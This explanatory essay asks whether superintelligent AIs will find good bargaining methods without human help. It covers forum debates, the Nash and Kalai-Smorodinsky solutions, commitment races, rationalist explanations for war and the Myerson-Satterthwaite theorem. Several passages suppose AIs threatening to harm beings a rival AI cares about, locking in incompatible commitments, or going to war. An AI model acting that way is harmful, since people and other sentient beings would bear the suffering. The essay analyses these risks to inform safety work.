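# Whether superintelligences will find good ways to bargain without human guidance

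## The claim that a superintelligence needs no help with bargaining

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement, but who prefer different agreements, try to settle on one. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether humans should study how future AI systems will bargain. They disagree mostly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Two such AIs, built by rival companies or states, might negotiate over territory or computing power. Some writers expect them to bargain so much better than people that human advice would be pointless.

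That view appears most plainly in a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Dawn Drescher had posted a question there, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, asking why so few people work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In a comment now in *All of Dawn Drescher's Comments + Replies*, she listed some promising lines of work, starting with bargaining. Game theorists have proposed several bargaining solutions, rules that each pick one agreement from the possible ones. Drescher asked whether any of these rules is "privileged in some impartial way", and whether AIs that favour different rules could use some procedure to elect one.

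One commenter did not see how the answers would help, since humans could hardly influence the rule AIs settle on after reflection. Drescher thought influencing that rule should at least be far easier than influencing the goals of every AI. Garrett Baker then wrote that a superintelligence "won't need humans to tell it the best bargaining math", and that anyone who tries to help is competing with it at a task it has strong incentives to be good at. Drescher replied that she was "not a fan of idealizing superintelligences". She expected them to descend from language models like GPT-4, the obvious comparison at the time, and to bargain in ways they had picked up in training. She thought people might still train enough AIs towards one method for others to follow.

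Drescher had also posted *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter raised the same objection from Drescher's own argument. Drescher had written that any somewhat rational AI would voluntarily adopt a good way of avoiding conflict, because nobody wants to lose out on gains from trade. The commenter asked why the AIs would not then find and implement it themselves. On this view, human work would matter only if some kinds of AI avoid conflict and others do not, so that people have to take care to build the right kind. Another participant accepted the commenter's reasoning but still called AI conflict a top priority, arguing that some "rational" AIs would not avoid conflict by default.

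### Bargaining problems and two standard games

Suppose two shipping firms, A and B, can build a shared harbour. A northern site would be worth 6 to A and 3 to B, and a southern site 3 to A and 6 to B. A small harbour halfway between would be worth 2 to each. If they don't agree, neither firm builds and both get 0. This is a bargaining problem because both firms gain from any of the sites but prefer different ones. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines such a problem as a set *F* of all the payoff pairs the parties could agree on and a disagreement point *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂), the payoffs they get without an agreement. For the harbour, *d* = (0, 0).

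An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The small harbour is not efficient, because both firms would do better at either of the other sites. North and south are both efficient, and so is a coin toss between them, which is worth 4.5 to each firm on average. Pareto efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine who gets the larger share, so the firms also need a bargaining solution. The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient agreement that keeps their gains in proportion to the most each could have gained. Both rules pick the coin toss here (for the Nash solution, 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 beats 6 × 3 = 18), but they can pick different agreements when the two sides' prospects differ more.

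According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail, may be whatever happens when everyone pursues their own interest, or it may be a "threat point", at which each party acts to get the best deal out of the bargaining. If firm A can credibly threaten to blockade B's existing port unless B accepts the northern site, B has a reason to accept terms it would otherwise reject, because it would lose something if talks failed.

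A bargaining failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than some agreement they could have made. The firms fail if each insists on its favourite site until the investors leave. Two states fail if they fight a war and then sign a treaty they could have signed before it.

Much of the debate uses two simple games. In the Ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money, say $10, and offers a share to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, and there is no second round. Every division of the full $10 is Pareto-efficient, since a dollar more for one player is a dollar less for the other, and a refusal is a bargaining failure. A responder who cares only about the money does better to take $1 than to refuse it, and a proposer who foresees this will offer $1. But if the proposer believes that the responder will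 refuse anything below $5, the best offer is $5. The responder gains from having that reputation, but forgoes the money offered whenever a proposer offers less anyway and the responder refuses.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. A driver who swerves while the other drives on loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. With A's payoff first in each pair, the game might look like this:

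| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other will drive on does best to swerve, and a driver who is sure the other will swerve does best to drive on. The game therefore has two equilibria (combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice) in which neither driver chooses at random. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) identifies this kind of situation as a particular danger for AI systems, because players who rank several efficient equilibria differently may fail to coordinate on any of them.

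Chicken is also the usual illustration of a commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later behaviour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the example of a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window and so can no longer swerve. The other driver must now choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, and swerves. The first driver wins by giving up an option. This goes wrong when both drivers try it, and *The Commitment Races problem* describes them throwing out their wheels at the same moment, each unaware of what the other is doing. Commitments can also be conditional, as when a responder in the Ultimatum game binds itself to refuse any offer under $5 and accept the rest.

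### What is at stake

Drescher thinks that averting s-risks mostly means preventing conflict between AIs. Once there are several powerful AIs, one coordination failure can be enough to start a war, and she suggested that an AI with as little as 1% of the others' power could cause that failure. Her rough guesses were maybe a 90% chance that several AIs rise to power together, and anywhere from a 0.1% to a 10% chance of an s-risk between the time of writing and shortly after the first superintelligence.

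A failed negotiation between machines could cause suffering if one of them cares about beings that can suffer, because a threat works only if it is directed at something the other side cares about. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter remarked that nobody can blackmail a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a goal no human shares, by threatening to simulate torture, because it cares only about paperclips. The commenter wondered whether Drescher had in mind almost aligned AIs, whose goals are close to human ones but don't fully match them. Drescher said she meant exactly this case, and added that an AI that merely seems aligned could also invite trouble. An opponent can pressure such an AI by threatening people or other beings that can suffer. If the AI does not give in, the opponent may carry out the threat and harm those the AI was trying to protect.

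Baker was not concerned about wars between unaligned AIs, arguing that their values would be unrelated to human ones and that wars end anyway. Drescher replied that she was already worried about wars that end.

Some of the problem arises with AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) discusses it for any AI systems that act on people's behalf, for instance in commercial negotiations. If developers train these systems separately, the systems may have incompatible norms for reaching a deal. Disagreements about fairness have similarly held up cooperation between countries on climate policy.

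Whether humans should work on bargaining now depends on both the size of the danger and whether their help is needed. Drescher estimated that perhaps a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment, the attempt to make AIs pursue what humans want. If a superintelligence will solve bargaining anyway, those few people are wasting effort they could put into alignment. Baker's argument doesn't give a similar reason to neglect alignment, because an AI with inhuman goals has a strong incentive to become good at bargaining but no obvious incentive to start wanting what humans want.

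Drescher's example of a useful contribution was escrow, in which a neutral party holds the goods or the money until both sides have delivered. Two people who could trade but do not trust each other may end up fighting. Once somebody invents escrow, they can often trade, whatever either of them values. This was a modest aim, and she did not hope to find an argument for human values that every AI would accept. Baker's objection applies to escrow as much as to any theorem about bargaining, since a superintelligence that needed escrow could presumably invent it.

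### The argument in five premises

Baker made the case in two sentences, which take a good deal for granted. Written out so that the conclusion follows, the argument has five premises:

1. Bargaining well pays, so a superintelligence will be good at it.
2. There is a best method of bargaining to find.
3. Parties that are good at bargaining will reach agreement with each other.
4. The AI will find the method before anyone does anything irreversible.
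5. What the AI settles on will also be good by human lights.

The conclusion is that humans cannot improve on what the AI will do by itself.

Baker makes only the first premise fully explicit. It compares the AI's bargaining skill with that of human theorists, who have less ability and usually less to lose, and does not require the AI to be kind or fair. A paperclip maximiser that strikes better deals ends up with more paperclips, and almost any other goal gives an AI the same reason to learn to bargain.

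The second premise, suggested by the phrase "the best bargaining math", is that bargaining has a right answer which any sufficiently able reasoner will reach, just as two people who multiply the same numbers correctly get the same product. Drescher treats this as unsettled in asking about a privileged bargaining solution. If there is such an answer, two superintelligences with different makers and no contact would both arrive at it, and each could expect the other to use it. In the harbour case, both firms would come to the first meeting already intending to toss a coin.

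The third premise moves the argument from what one AI can do to what happens between two. Baker supported it by asking why either of two AIs would start a war if they knew it would last forever, or merely thought it might. By definition, a bargaining failure means that the two sides missed an agreement both would have preferred. On this view, clever parties would not pass up such an agreement, just as neither shipping firm, if it were sensible, would accept 0 when it could have had 3.

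The fourth premise is that the AI will reflect before anything irreversible happens. The commenter who first challenged Drescher assumed this by speaking of what AIs settle on "after reflection". But a war could come first, or a commitment that the AI can't undo, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The premise has to cover the AI's makers and its less capable predecessors as well as the AI itself, because any of them might bind it before it has worked out how it ought to bargain.

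As for the fifth premise, the best method for an AI is the one that best serves the AI's goals, but humans who leave bargaining to it need the result to be acceptable to them too. Two AIs could reach a deal that suits both and leaves people with nothing. The premise is easiest to accept for an intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its human principals want, since a good deal for the AI is then meant to be good for them. Baker did not rely on the premise for unaligned AIs, having said that their wars were of no concern.

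The first two premises together imply only that no human will understand bargaining better than a superintelligence does. That is enough to make writing textbooks for one look futile. The stronger conclusion, that nothing people do now could make its bargaining turn out better, also requires the other three premises. Someone could accept every claim about the AI's intelligence and still want a say in what commitments bind it by the time it becomes intelligent, or in whose interests it represents when it bargains.

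## What would make one bargaining method the best

Baker's phrase "the best bargaining math" can mean at least three things: the method that wins the most for the agent using it, the method that leads to Pareto-efficient outcomes when every party uses it, or the method whose outcomes are morally good, for instance because they are fair. The argument for leaving bargaining to a superintelligence is straightforward only if one method is best in all of these senses. Baker's appeal to incentives covers only the first. But two AIs avoid a bargaining failure only if their methods also work well together, and humans have reason to be content only if the results are morally good.

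A bargaining method can do well by one standard and badly by another. Suppose two agents split $10 by naming their demands at the same moment, and get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. An agent that always demands $9 does very well against opponents who demand $1, but two such agents get nothing. An agent that always demands $1 is no threat to anyone, but it earns little, and two of them leave $8 unclaimed. A rule that gives everything to whichever party comes first in the alphabet wastes nothing if both obey it, but it is grossly unfair. Kıbrıs's survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008) describes "dictatorial" rules like this one as very well-behaved except that they don't treat the parties alike.

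### Agreeing to cooperate and agreeing on terms

Some of the optimism about superintelligence comes from collective action problems, which cleverness may well solve. In these problems, all parties would prefer the same efficient outcome to the one they are heading for, but mistrust or bad incentives keep them from reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) retells the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers manning mortars at a mountain pass. If both stay, each gets a payoff of 2. If both flee, the enemy captures them and each gets 1. If only one flees, he gets 3 and the one who stayed gets 0. Each soldier does better to flee whatever the other does, so both flee, although each would be better off if both stayed.

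A conditional commitment fixes this. If each soldier can bind himself to stay provided the other does the same, both stay. Superintelligences may be far better than soldiers at making such promises credible.

The same device does not settle a bargaining problem, where the parties prefer different efficient outcomes. In the harbour case, firm A can offer to bind itself to the northern site if B does likewise, and B can make the same offer for the southern site. Even if the firms trust each other completely, these offers do not settle which site to use. Drescher's escrow also addresses mistrust, and parties who use it still have to agree on a price. The obstacle here is that the agents want different terms, and making both of them smarter does not remove it.

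Even the soldiers could run into a bargaining problem. Suppose they can draw lots, and one insists on a one-in-four chance of slipping away while the other stays. On average this is worth 2.25 to him and 1.5 to his comrade, and both do better than the 1 they would each get by fleeing together. The arrangement is also Pareto-efficient, so the comrade can't object that it wastes anything, only that he prefers a different deal.

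### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

In one example, two parties, A and B, can agree on payoffs of (0, 10), (6, 8) or (10, 0), with A's payoff first, or on any lottery between these. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The possible payoffs fill the convex hull of these three points and (0, 0), which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all four. Its efficient edge consists of two straight lines, from (0, 10) to (6, 8) and from (6, 8) to (10, 0).

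The Nash solution picks (6, 8), where the product of the two gains is highest, at 48. Moving along the edge in either direction lowers the product: (5.7, 8.1) gives about 46.2 and (6.3, 7.4) about 46.6. Each party could gain at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which keeps gains in proportion to those maximums, gives them equal payoffs of about 6.67 each. A lottery with a five-in-six chance of (6, 8) and a one-in-six chance of (10, 0) achieves this. A prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and B prefers the Nash solution.

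Each solution comes with a proof that it is the only one that meets certain requirements, which game theorists call axioms. Nash (1950) gave the first such proof in *The Bargaining Problem*. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of four axioms and arrived at a different solution. As Kıbrıs presents them, the two sets differ in only one axiom.

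| Axiom | What it requires | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Measuring a party's payoffs in other units does not change the agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options that the parties did not choose does not change the agreement | Yes | No |
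| Individual monotonicity | New options do not hurt a party if they leave the other party's best possible payoff as it was | No | Yes |

The example can illustrate Nash's proof. Scale invariance allows us to divide A's payoffs by 6 and B's by 8, which turns (6, 8) into (1, 1). The other two agreements become (0, 1.25) and about (1.67, 0). No outcome has payoffs that add up to more than 2, so all of them fit inside a larger triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A and B are in identical positions in that triangle, so (1, 1) is the only agreement that satisfies both symmetry and efficiency. When we remove the outcomes that aren't in the original problem, (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it remains the agreement. In the original units, it is (6, 8).

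The proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from a smaller problem and adds options. We first divide both parties' payoffs by 10, so that each could get at most 1, and keep only the shape with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.67, 0.67) and (0, 1). This shape is symmetric, so the parties agree on (0.67, 0.67). We then put back the missing outcomes. They don't change the most that either party could get, so by monotonicity neither may lose. Neither can gain without the other losing, because (0.67, 0.67) is also on the efficient edge of the full problem, so the agreement stays there.

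Both disputed axioms sound reasonable, but they can lead to different agreements. Suppose an outside authority bans any agreement that gives A more than 6. The Nash solution stays at (6, 8), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (5, 8.33) because A's best possible payoff has dropped from 10 to 6. Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would choose an agreement from many options, they should also be willing to rule out some of the others beforehand. A critic can answer that the banned outcomes mattered, since A could have offered to give them up in return for concessions from B.

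Now suppose instead that an invention makes (10, 7) possible. Whatever A receives, B could now have at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), and B drops from 8 to 7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.69, 7.69), which gives both more than it did before. A defender of Nash could say that A's payoff rises by two thirds while B's falls by only an eighth, and that the product rule is meant to make such trades.

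### What the proofs leave open

*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no rule meeting the three axioms the two solutions share can satisfy both independence and monotonicity, so no rule can satisfy everybody. A superintelligence could easily confirm the proofs behind both solutions, but each proof only shows which rule follows from certain axioms. Two bargainers who start from different axioms can both reason perfectly and get different answers, unlike two people multiplying the same numbers, who already mean the same thing by multiplication. A new theorem might make one set of axioms look more attractive, but it would need premises of its own, and the party that did worse under the result could reject them.

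Even the axioms that Nash shares with Kalai and Smorodinsky are open to dispute. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a basic split in bargaining theory over what the payoff numbers mean. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat them as arbitrary scales that cannot be compared between people. The egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the same gain, and the utilitarian solution, which maximises the total, need comparable numbers. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods, and his solution picks a trade in which Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't show that Bill did better, because multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would describe the same preferences.

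Kıbrıs illustrates the choice with a negotiation over a tariff between 0 and 1. The European Union wants a low tariff, and a country applying to join wants a high one. If each side's payoff changes linearly with the tariff, all the usual rules that treat the sides alike give a tariff of ½. Doubling the Union's payoff numbers leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs at ½ but raises the egalitarian one to ⅔.

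Whether a bargaining rule is morally good depends partly on whether it compares the parties' needs. Most people judging a deal want to know who needed the goods more. A rule that ignores all comparisons between the parties would treat someone bargaining for medicine like someone bargaining for ornaments if their attitudes to lotteries matched.

Both rules also favour the party that minds risk less. In the accession talks, if the candidate country becomes more averse to risk while the Union does not, the tariff falls from 0.5 to 0.33 under Nash and to 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a split with the same mathematical form and notes that the choice of rule visibly changes the answer as soon as the parties' attitudes to risk differ. People who would be badly hurt by a loss often have good reason to avoid risk, so such a rule may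 give the least to those who most need a deal. It also rewards bluffing about risk. In Kıbrıs's version of the talks with private information, the country gets the tariff back to 0.5 under the Nash rule by pretending not to mind risk.

Threats are a further difficulty. Nash's 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, which leaves out armed states and would leave out most pairs of powerful AIs. Suppose that in the example A becomes able to lower B's utility by 8 if they fail to agree, which moves the disagreement point to (0, −8). The Nash solution moves from (6, 8) to (7, 6), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from (6.67, 6.67) to about (7.37, 5.26). Both agreements are still efficient and A never has to carry out the threat, but under both rules A gains from having acquired it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*,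 a forum post, describes how parties who know that a symmetric rule will divide the surplus over their fallback will each choose the fallback that helps them most in the division.

Even symmetry may not hold between AIs, since Nash introduced it to express equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs explains that without symmetry, Nash's other axioms allow a family of weighted solutions in which the more powerful party's gain counts for more. In the example, giving A twice B's weight produces (6.67, 6.67), which is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement. An observer who saw only this result could not tell whether the parties had used a different rule or had unequal power.

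The mathematics does rule out many options. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* considers a game with two efficient outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial standard ranks it higher, because (15, 10) gives more to both the worse-off player and the better-off player. If the game is symmetric and the players can toss a coin that both can see, all impartial standards select a fair toss, as in the harbour case. For problems like these, premise 2 is close to true.

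When the parties' positions differ, respectable standards again give different answers. In another game from the same paper, the players can coordinate on (4, 1) or on (2, 2). The first is best under the utilitarian standard because the total is larger, and the second is best under the egalitarian standard because the worse-off player gets more. A coin toss between the two is best under the Nash standard because it gives the highest product of the players' expected payoffs.

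The rules can also give very different results. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite described in a 1954 lecture two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who disturb each other when they play. In the version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution gives Luke a share of 1/14 and Matthew 13/14. A proportional solution, which equalises gains after weighting them, gives Luke 7/23, more than four times as much.

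### Why the winning method depends on the opponent

An AI that cares only about winning could ignore the arguments about fairness and use whichever rule gives it the highest payoff. Suppose that, in the example, each party demands the payoff its chosen rule assigns to it, and both get 0 if the demands are incompatible. Then the best rule for one party depends on which rule the other chooses.

| | B demands 8 (Nash) | B demands 6.67 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
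|---|---|---|
| A demands 6 (Nash) | 6, 8 | 6, 6.67 |
| A demands 6.67 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0, 0 | 6.67, 6.67 |

If A insists on 6.67 and B on 8, no agreement satisfies both, because B can get at most 6.67 if A gets that much. Both leave with nothing, even though each asks only for what a well-known, symmetric and efficient rule would give it. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs locked in these same two rules early and ended up at war.

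If both use Nash, or both use Kalai-Smorodinsky, neither gains by switching alone. A does better asking for 6.67 than for 6 only if it is more than 90% sure that B will not ask for 8. B does better asking for 8 than for 6.67 only if it is more than about 83% sure that A will ask for 6. When neither has much idea what the other will do, both should be cautious, so A asks for 6 and B for 6.67. They reach a deal, but B could have had 1.33 more without A getting less. However well they reason, they can't work out how likely each demand is from the payoffs alone.

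Nash hoped to do better by modelling the negotiation itself. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) describes two ways to derive a solution, from axioms and from a model of how the players negotiate. If a plausible negotiation always ended at the Nash solution, competent self-interested bargainers would reach it even if people rejected independence as an axiom.

There is some support for this. Kıbrıs reports a game by the economist Eric van Damme in which each party announces a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the parties discard all outcomes that give anyone more than they asked for, then apply the rules again to what remains. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to announce the Nash solution. In the worked example, if A announces Kalai-Smorodinsky and B announces Nash, A's claim falls from 6.67 to 6.25, then to about 6.10, and ends at 6, so A gains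 nothing over announcing Nash. B's claim stays at 8 because discarding options does not move the Nash solution as long as (6, 8) remains.

The result depends on a procedure in which conflicting claims only shrink the options. If conflicting claims instead leave both parties with 0, as in the table, either rule can be an equilibrium. Kıbrıs also cites a game designed by the economist Hervé Moulin whose equilibrium is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. So parties who disagree about the rule could disagree about the procedure for the same reason.

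Alternating offers are a more natural procedure. Two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each refusal multiplies its value to both by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, so the current proposer must offer δ times a proposer's share, and keeps 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5 the first proposer gets two thirds, and with δ = 0.9 about 53%. As both parties become very patient, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches the Nash solution, which here is an equal split. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that a negotiated result means almost nothing unless one also knows the protocol and the discount factor. An AI that could wait longer than its rival, or that got to set the order of offers, would have no selfish reason to accept the equal split.

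Other derivations depend just as much on their assumptions. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, shows that demanding the Nash share is optimal for both players if their beliefs about each other meet three conditions. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norm a society could sustain most easily when people can break it at a cost. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about those costs. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) models how a norm evolves in a population. Changing its assumptions about how people choose replaces the Nash solution with a new one.

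Evolutionary models also show how a fair method can lose. In one, members of a population meet in pairs and each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a prize, and neither gets anything if their demands exceed the whole. Demands that earn more become more common. The *Notes* report that when the philosopher Brian Skyrms ran such a model from 10,000 random starting points, 62% of the runs ended with everyone demanding half. The other notable outcome is a mixture of modest players, who demand a third, and greedy players, who demand two thirds. If the population is split evenly between them, each kind earns a third on average. A newcomer who demands half gets it only from the modest players and so averages a quarter, even though everyone would get half if they all demanded it.

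A superintelligence would probably be much better than any human at working out which population of opponents it faced and what to demand from them. But the right demand would depend on those opponents, and human developers will have shaped many of them. Two AIs that had learned from different opponents, or expected different ones, could each find the method that wins most according to its own evidence and still make incompatible demands when they met.

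## Why rational agents can still fail to agree

Two AIs that make incompatible demands still have a strong reason to seek an agreement, because fighting destroys resources that both could have used. Premise 3, that parties good at bargaining will reach agreement with each other, depends on this reasoning. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth $100. A war would cost each side $20, and A would have a 70% chance of winning and taking the whole $100. On average, A can expect $50 from the war and B $10. If they divide the resources according to the odds instead, A gets $70 and B gets $30. On this view, sufficiently rational agents would agree on an estimate of each side's chance of winning and divide the resources in that proportion. Wars would happen only by mistake, and superintelligences would make few mistakes that large.

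*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives this view some support from political science. It proves that, under broad conditions, there is a deal both sides prefer to war. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and war costs *a* to A and *b* to B. A then expects *p* − *a* from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so both prefer any division that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. In the example, A would get between $50 and $90.

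The proof assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks the second assumption holds more often than it seems to, because parties can compensate each other or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a deal, even if one better than war nearly always exists. One side may know something the other doesn't and gain by misrepresenting it, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

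### Secrets and bluffs

Overconfidence seems to explain many wars. If A and B are both certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. But Fearon does not think overconfidence can lead fully rational parties to war. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. If generals draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated, their limited reasoning is to blame, and greater intelligence would help. Fearon suspects that limited reasoning may explain more of the historical disagreements about military strength than secrets do, which favours the optimists.

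Rational agents can also fail to agree because one side has secrets that it can't reveal credibly or safely. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better spies and knew how much their own army had improved. Fearon argues that they could not have corrected the Russians by telling them so, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

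Talk often fails to produce agreement even when it gives away no military advantage. If A demands less from opponents who say they are willing to fight, every opponent has a reason to say so, and A learns nothing from it. In Fearon's model, announcements that have no downside for the speaker don't change the risk of war. Mobilising troops is more informative, since a party that doesn't want to fight would hesitate to do it, but it can also make war more likely.

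A superintelligence would be much better than a nineteenth-century general at inferring secrets from indirect evidence, but its rival would also be much better at hiding them. Intelligence alone would not let it discover a fact for which its rival has left no evidence, or give it a reason to believe what its rival says.

### When a risk of war is worth taking

Suppose A and B are evenly matched in a dispute over $100. War would cost A $20, so A expects $30 from fighting. War would cost B either $10 or $40, and only B knows which. A tough B, whose cost is $10, expects $40 from fighting and accepts nothing less. A weak B, whose cost is $40, expects $10. A can make one final demand. If A demands $60, either type of B accepts. If A demands $90, a weak B accepts and a tough B fights.

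If A has good evidence that B is 80% likely to be weak, then demanding $90 brings A 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = $78 on average, which is better than a certain $60. So A demands $90, and one time in five there is a war. A can then expect $30 and B $40, although both would have preferred a split that gave A $45 and B $55.

A's demand was a mistake in those cases ex post, judged by how things turned out, but it was right ex ante, judged by what A knew when it chose. A cleverer A with the same information would have made the same demand. Fearon stresses that every costly war is inefficient ex post, because the parties could have had the same settlement without the damage. That doesn't mean either party chose badly. Baker asked why an AI would start a war that it knew might last forever. In this example neither party intends a war, but A chooses a demand that risks one.

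Baker's question still has some force, because agents should gamble less when war is worse. If war cost A $150, demanding $90 would bring A only $52 on average, so A would settle for $60. But A would go back to demanding $90 if it were 90% sure that B was weak. The prospect of a terrible war therefore deters the parties only if neither becomes too confident that the other will back down.

A could also have avoided the war by proposing an even split, which both kinds of B would accept. More generally, when both sides know the odds of victory and only the costs of war are secret, a split in proportion to those odds always works, as the optimists propose. But A has no selfish reason to offer the even split, since it would get only $50 instead of the $78 it expects from its final demand. And if the odds depend on secrets, such as a hidden weapon, there may be no split that both sides would always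 accept.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that for a large class of problems no negotiating procedure gets round the problem of secrets, so even a superintelligence could not invent one. In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. Both take part only if they expect not to lose by it, and no outsider adds money. If the possible values are spread continuously over ranges that overlap, no procedure produces a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

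The theorem covers even procedures that nobody has thought of yet. Any way of haggling could be replaced by a neutral broker who asks both parties for their true figures in confidence, then haggles on behalf of each as well as that party could have done. The outcome would be the same, and neither party would have a reason to lie, because lying could not improve on how the broker haggles for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine brokers to whom the parties would tell the truth.

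In the standard case, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The value is higher than the cost half the time, and when it is, the average difference is 1/3. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain per meeting would therefore be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

A broker could get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither trader's report affects the price that trader pays or receives, so neither gains by lying. But the buyer and the seller each receive the whole gain from the sale. On average, the two together receive 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, while the sales create only 1/6, and the broker has to pay the difference.

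The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why other brokers must pay the same amount. A buyer can always pretend to value the object slightly less than he does, so he will be honest only if honesty earns him at least as much. If every worthwhile sale happens, a buyer with value *v* gets the object with probability *v*, and his expected profit must grow at that rate as his value rises. His expected profit is therefore *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected profit also averages 1/6.

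The parties have to give up some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in the standard case, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A very simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of his value plus 1/12 and the seller asks for two thirds of her cost plus 1/4.

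If the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, he bids about 0.48 and she asks for about 0.52. There is no sale, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have been good for both. Neither has made a mistake. If the buyer bid his full value, he would gain almost nothing from the extra sales, and he would pay more in the sales that would have happened anyway.

The value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4 in 9/32 of all meetings, and the average gain in those meetings is 1/2. The best procedure therefore yields an average gain of 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64 per meeting, about 84% of the 1/6 that would result if every worthwhile sale took place. It loses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, the ones with the smallest gains.

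More sophisticated reasoning doesn't recover the loss. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford 2015) compares equilibrium play in the price-naming game with simpler reasoning that is common in experiments. Some traders assume that the other side names prices at random, and they bargain too hard. In the standard case, two of them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, and they get half of the attainable gains. Other traders assume that they are facing one of these naive traders, which makes them too cautious. But two of these cautious traders trade whenever the difference is more than about 1/6, so they make sales that two perfect reasoners would lose, and they gain more in total. A perfect reasoner who met a cautious trader would profit from that caution.

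The theorem has limits. "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (Myerson and Satterthwaite, *JET* 1983) assumes, among other things, that the traders cannot prove what the object is worth to them. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost, a fixed price between the two always works. Adding more buyers and sellers also shrinks the loss per person towards zero, but that helps little if the bargainers are two dominant AIs.

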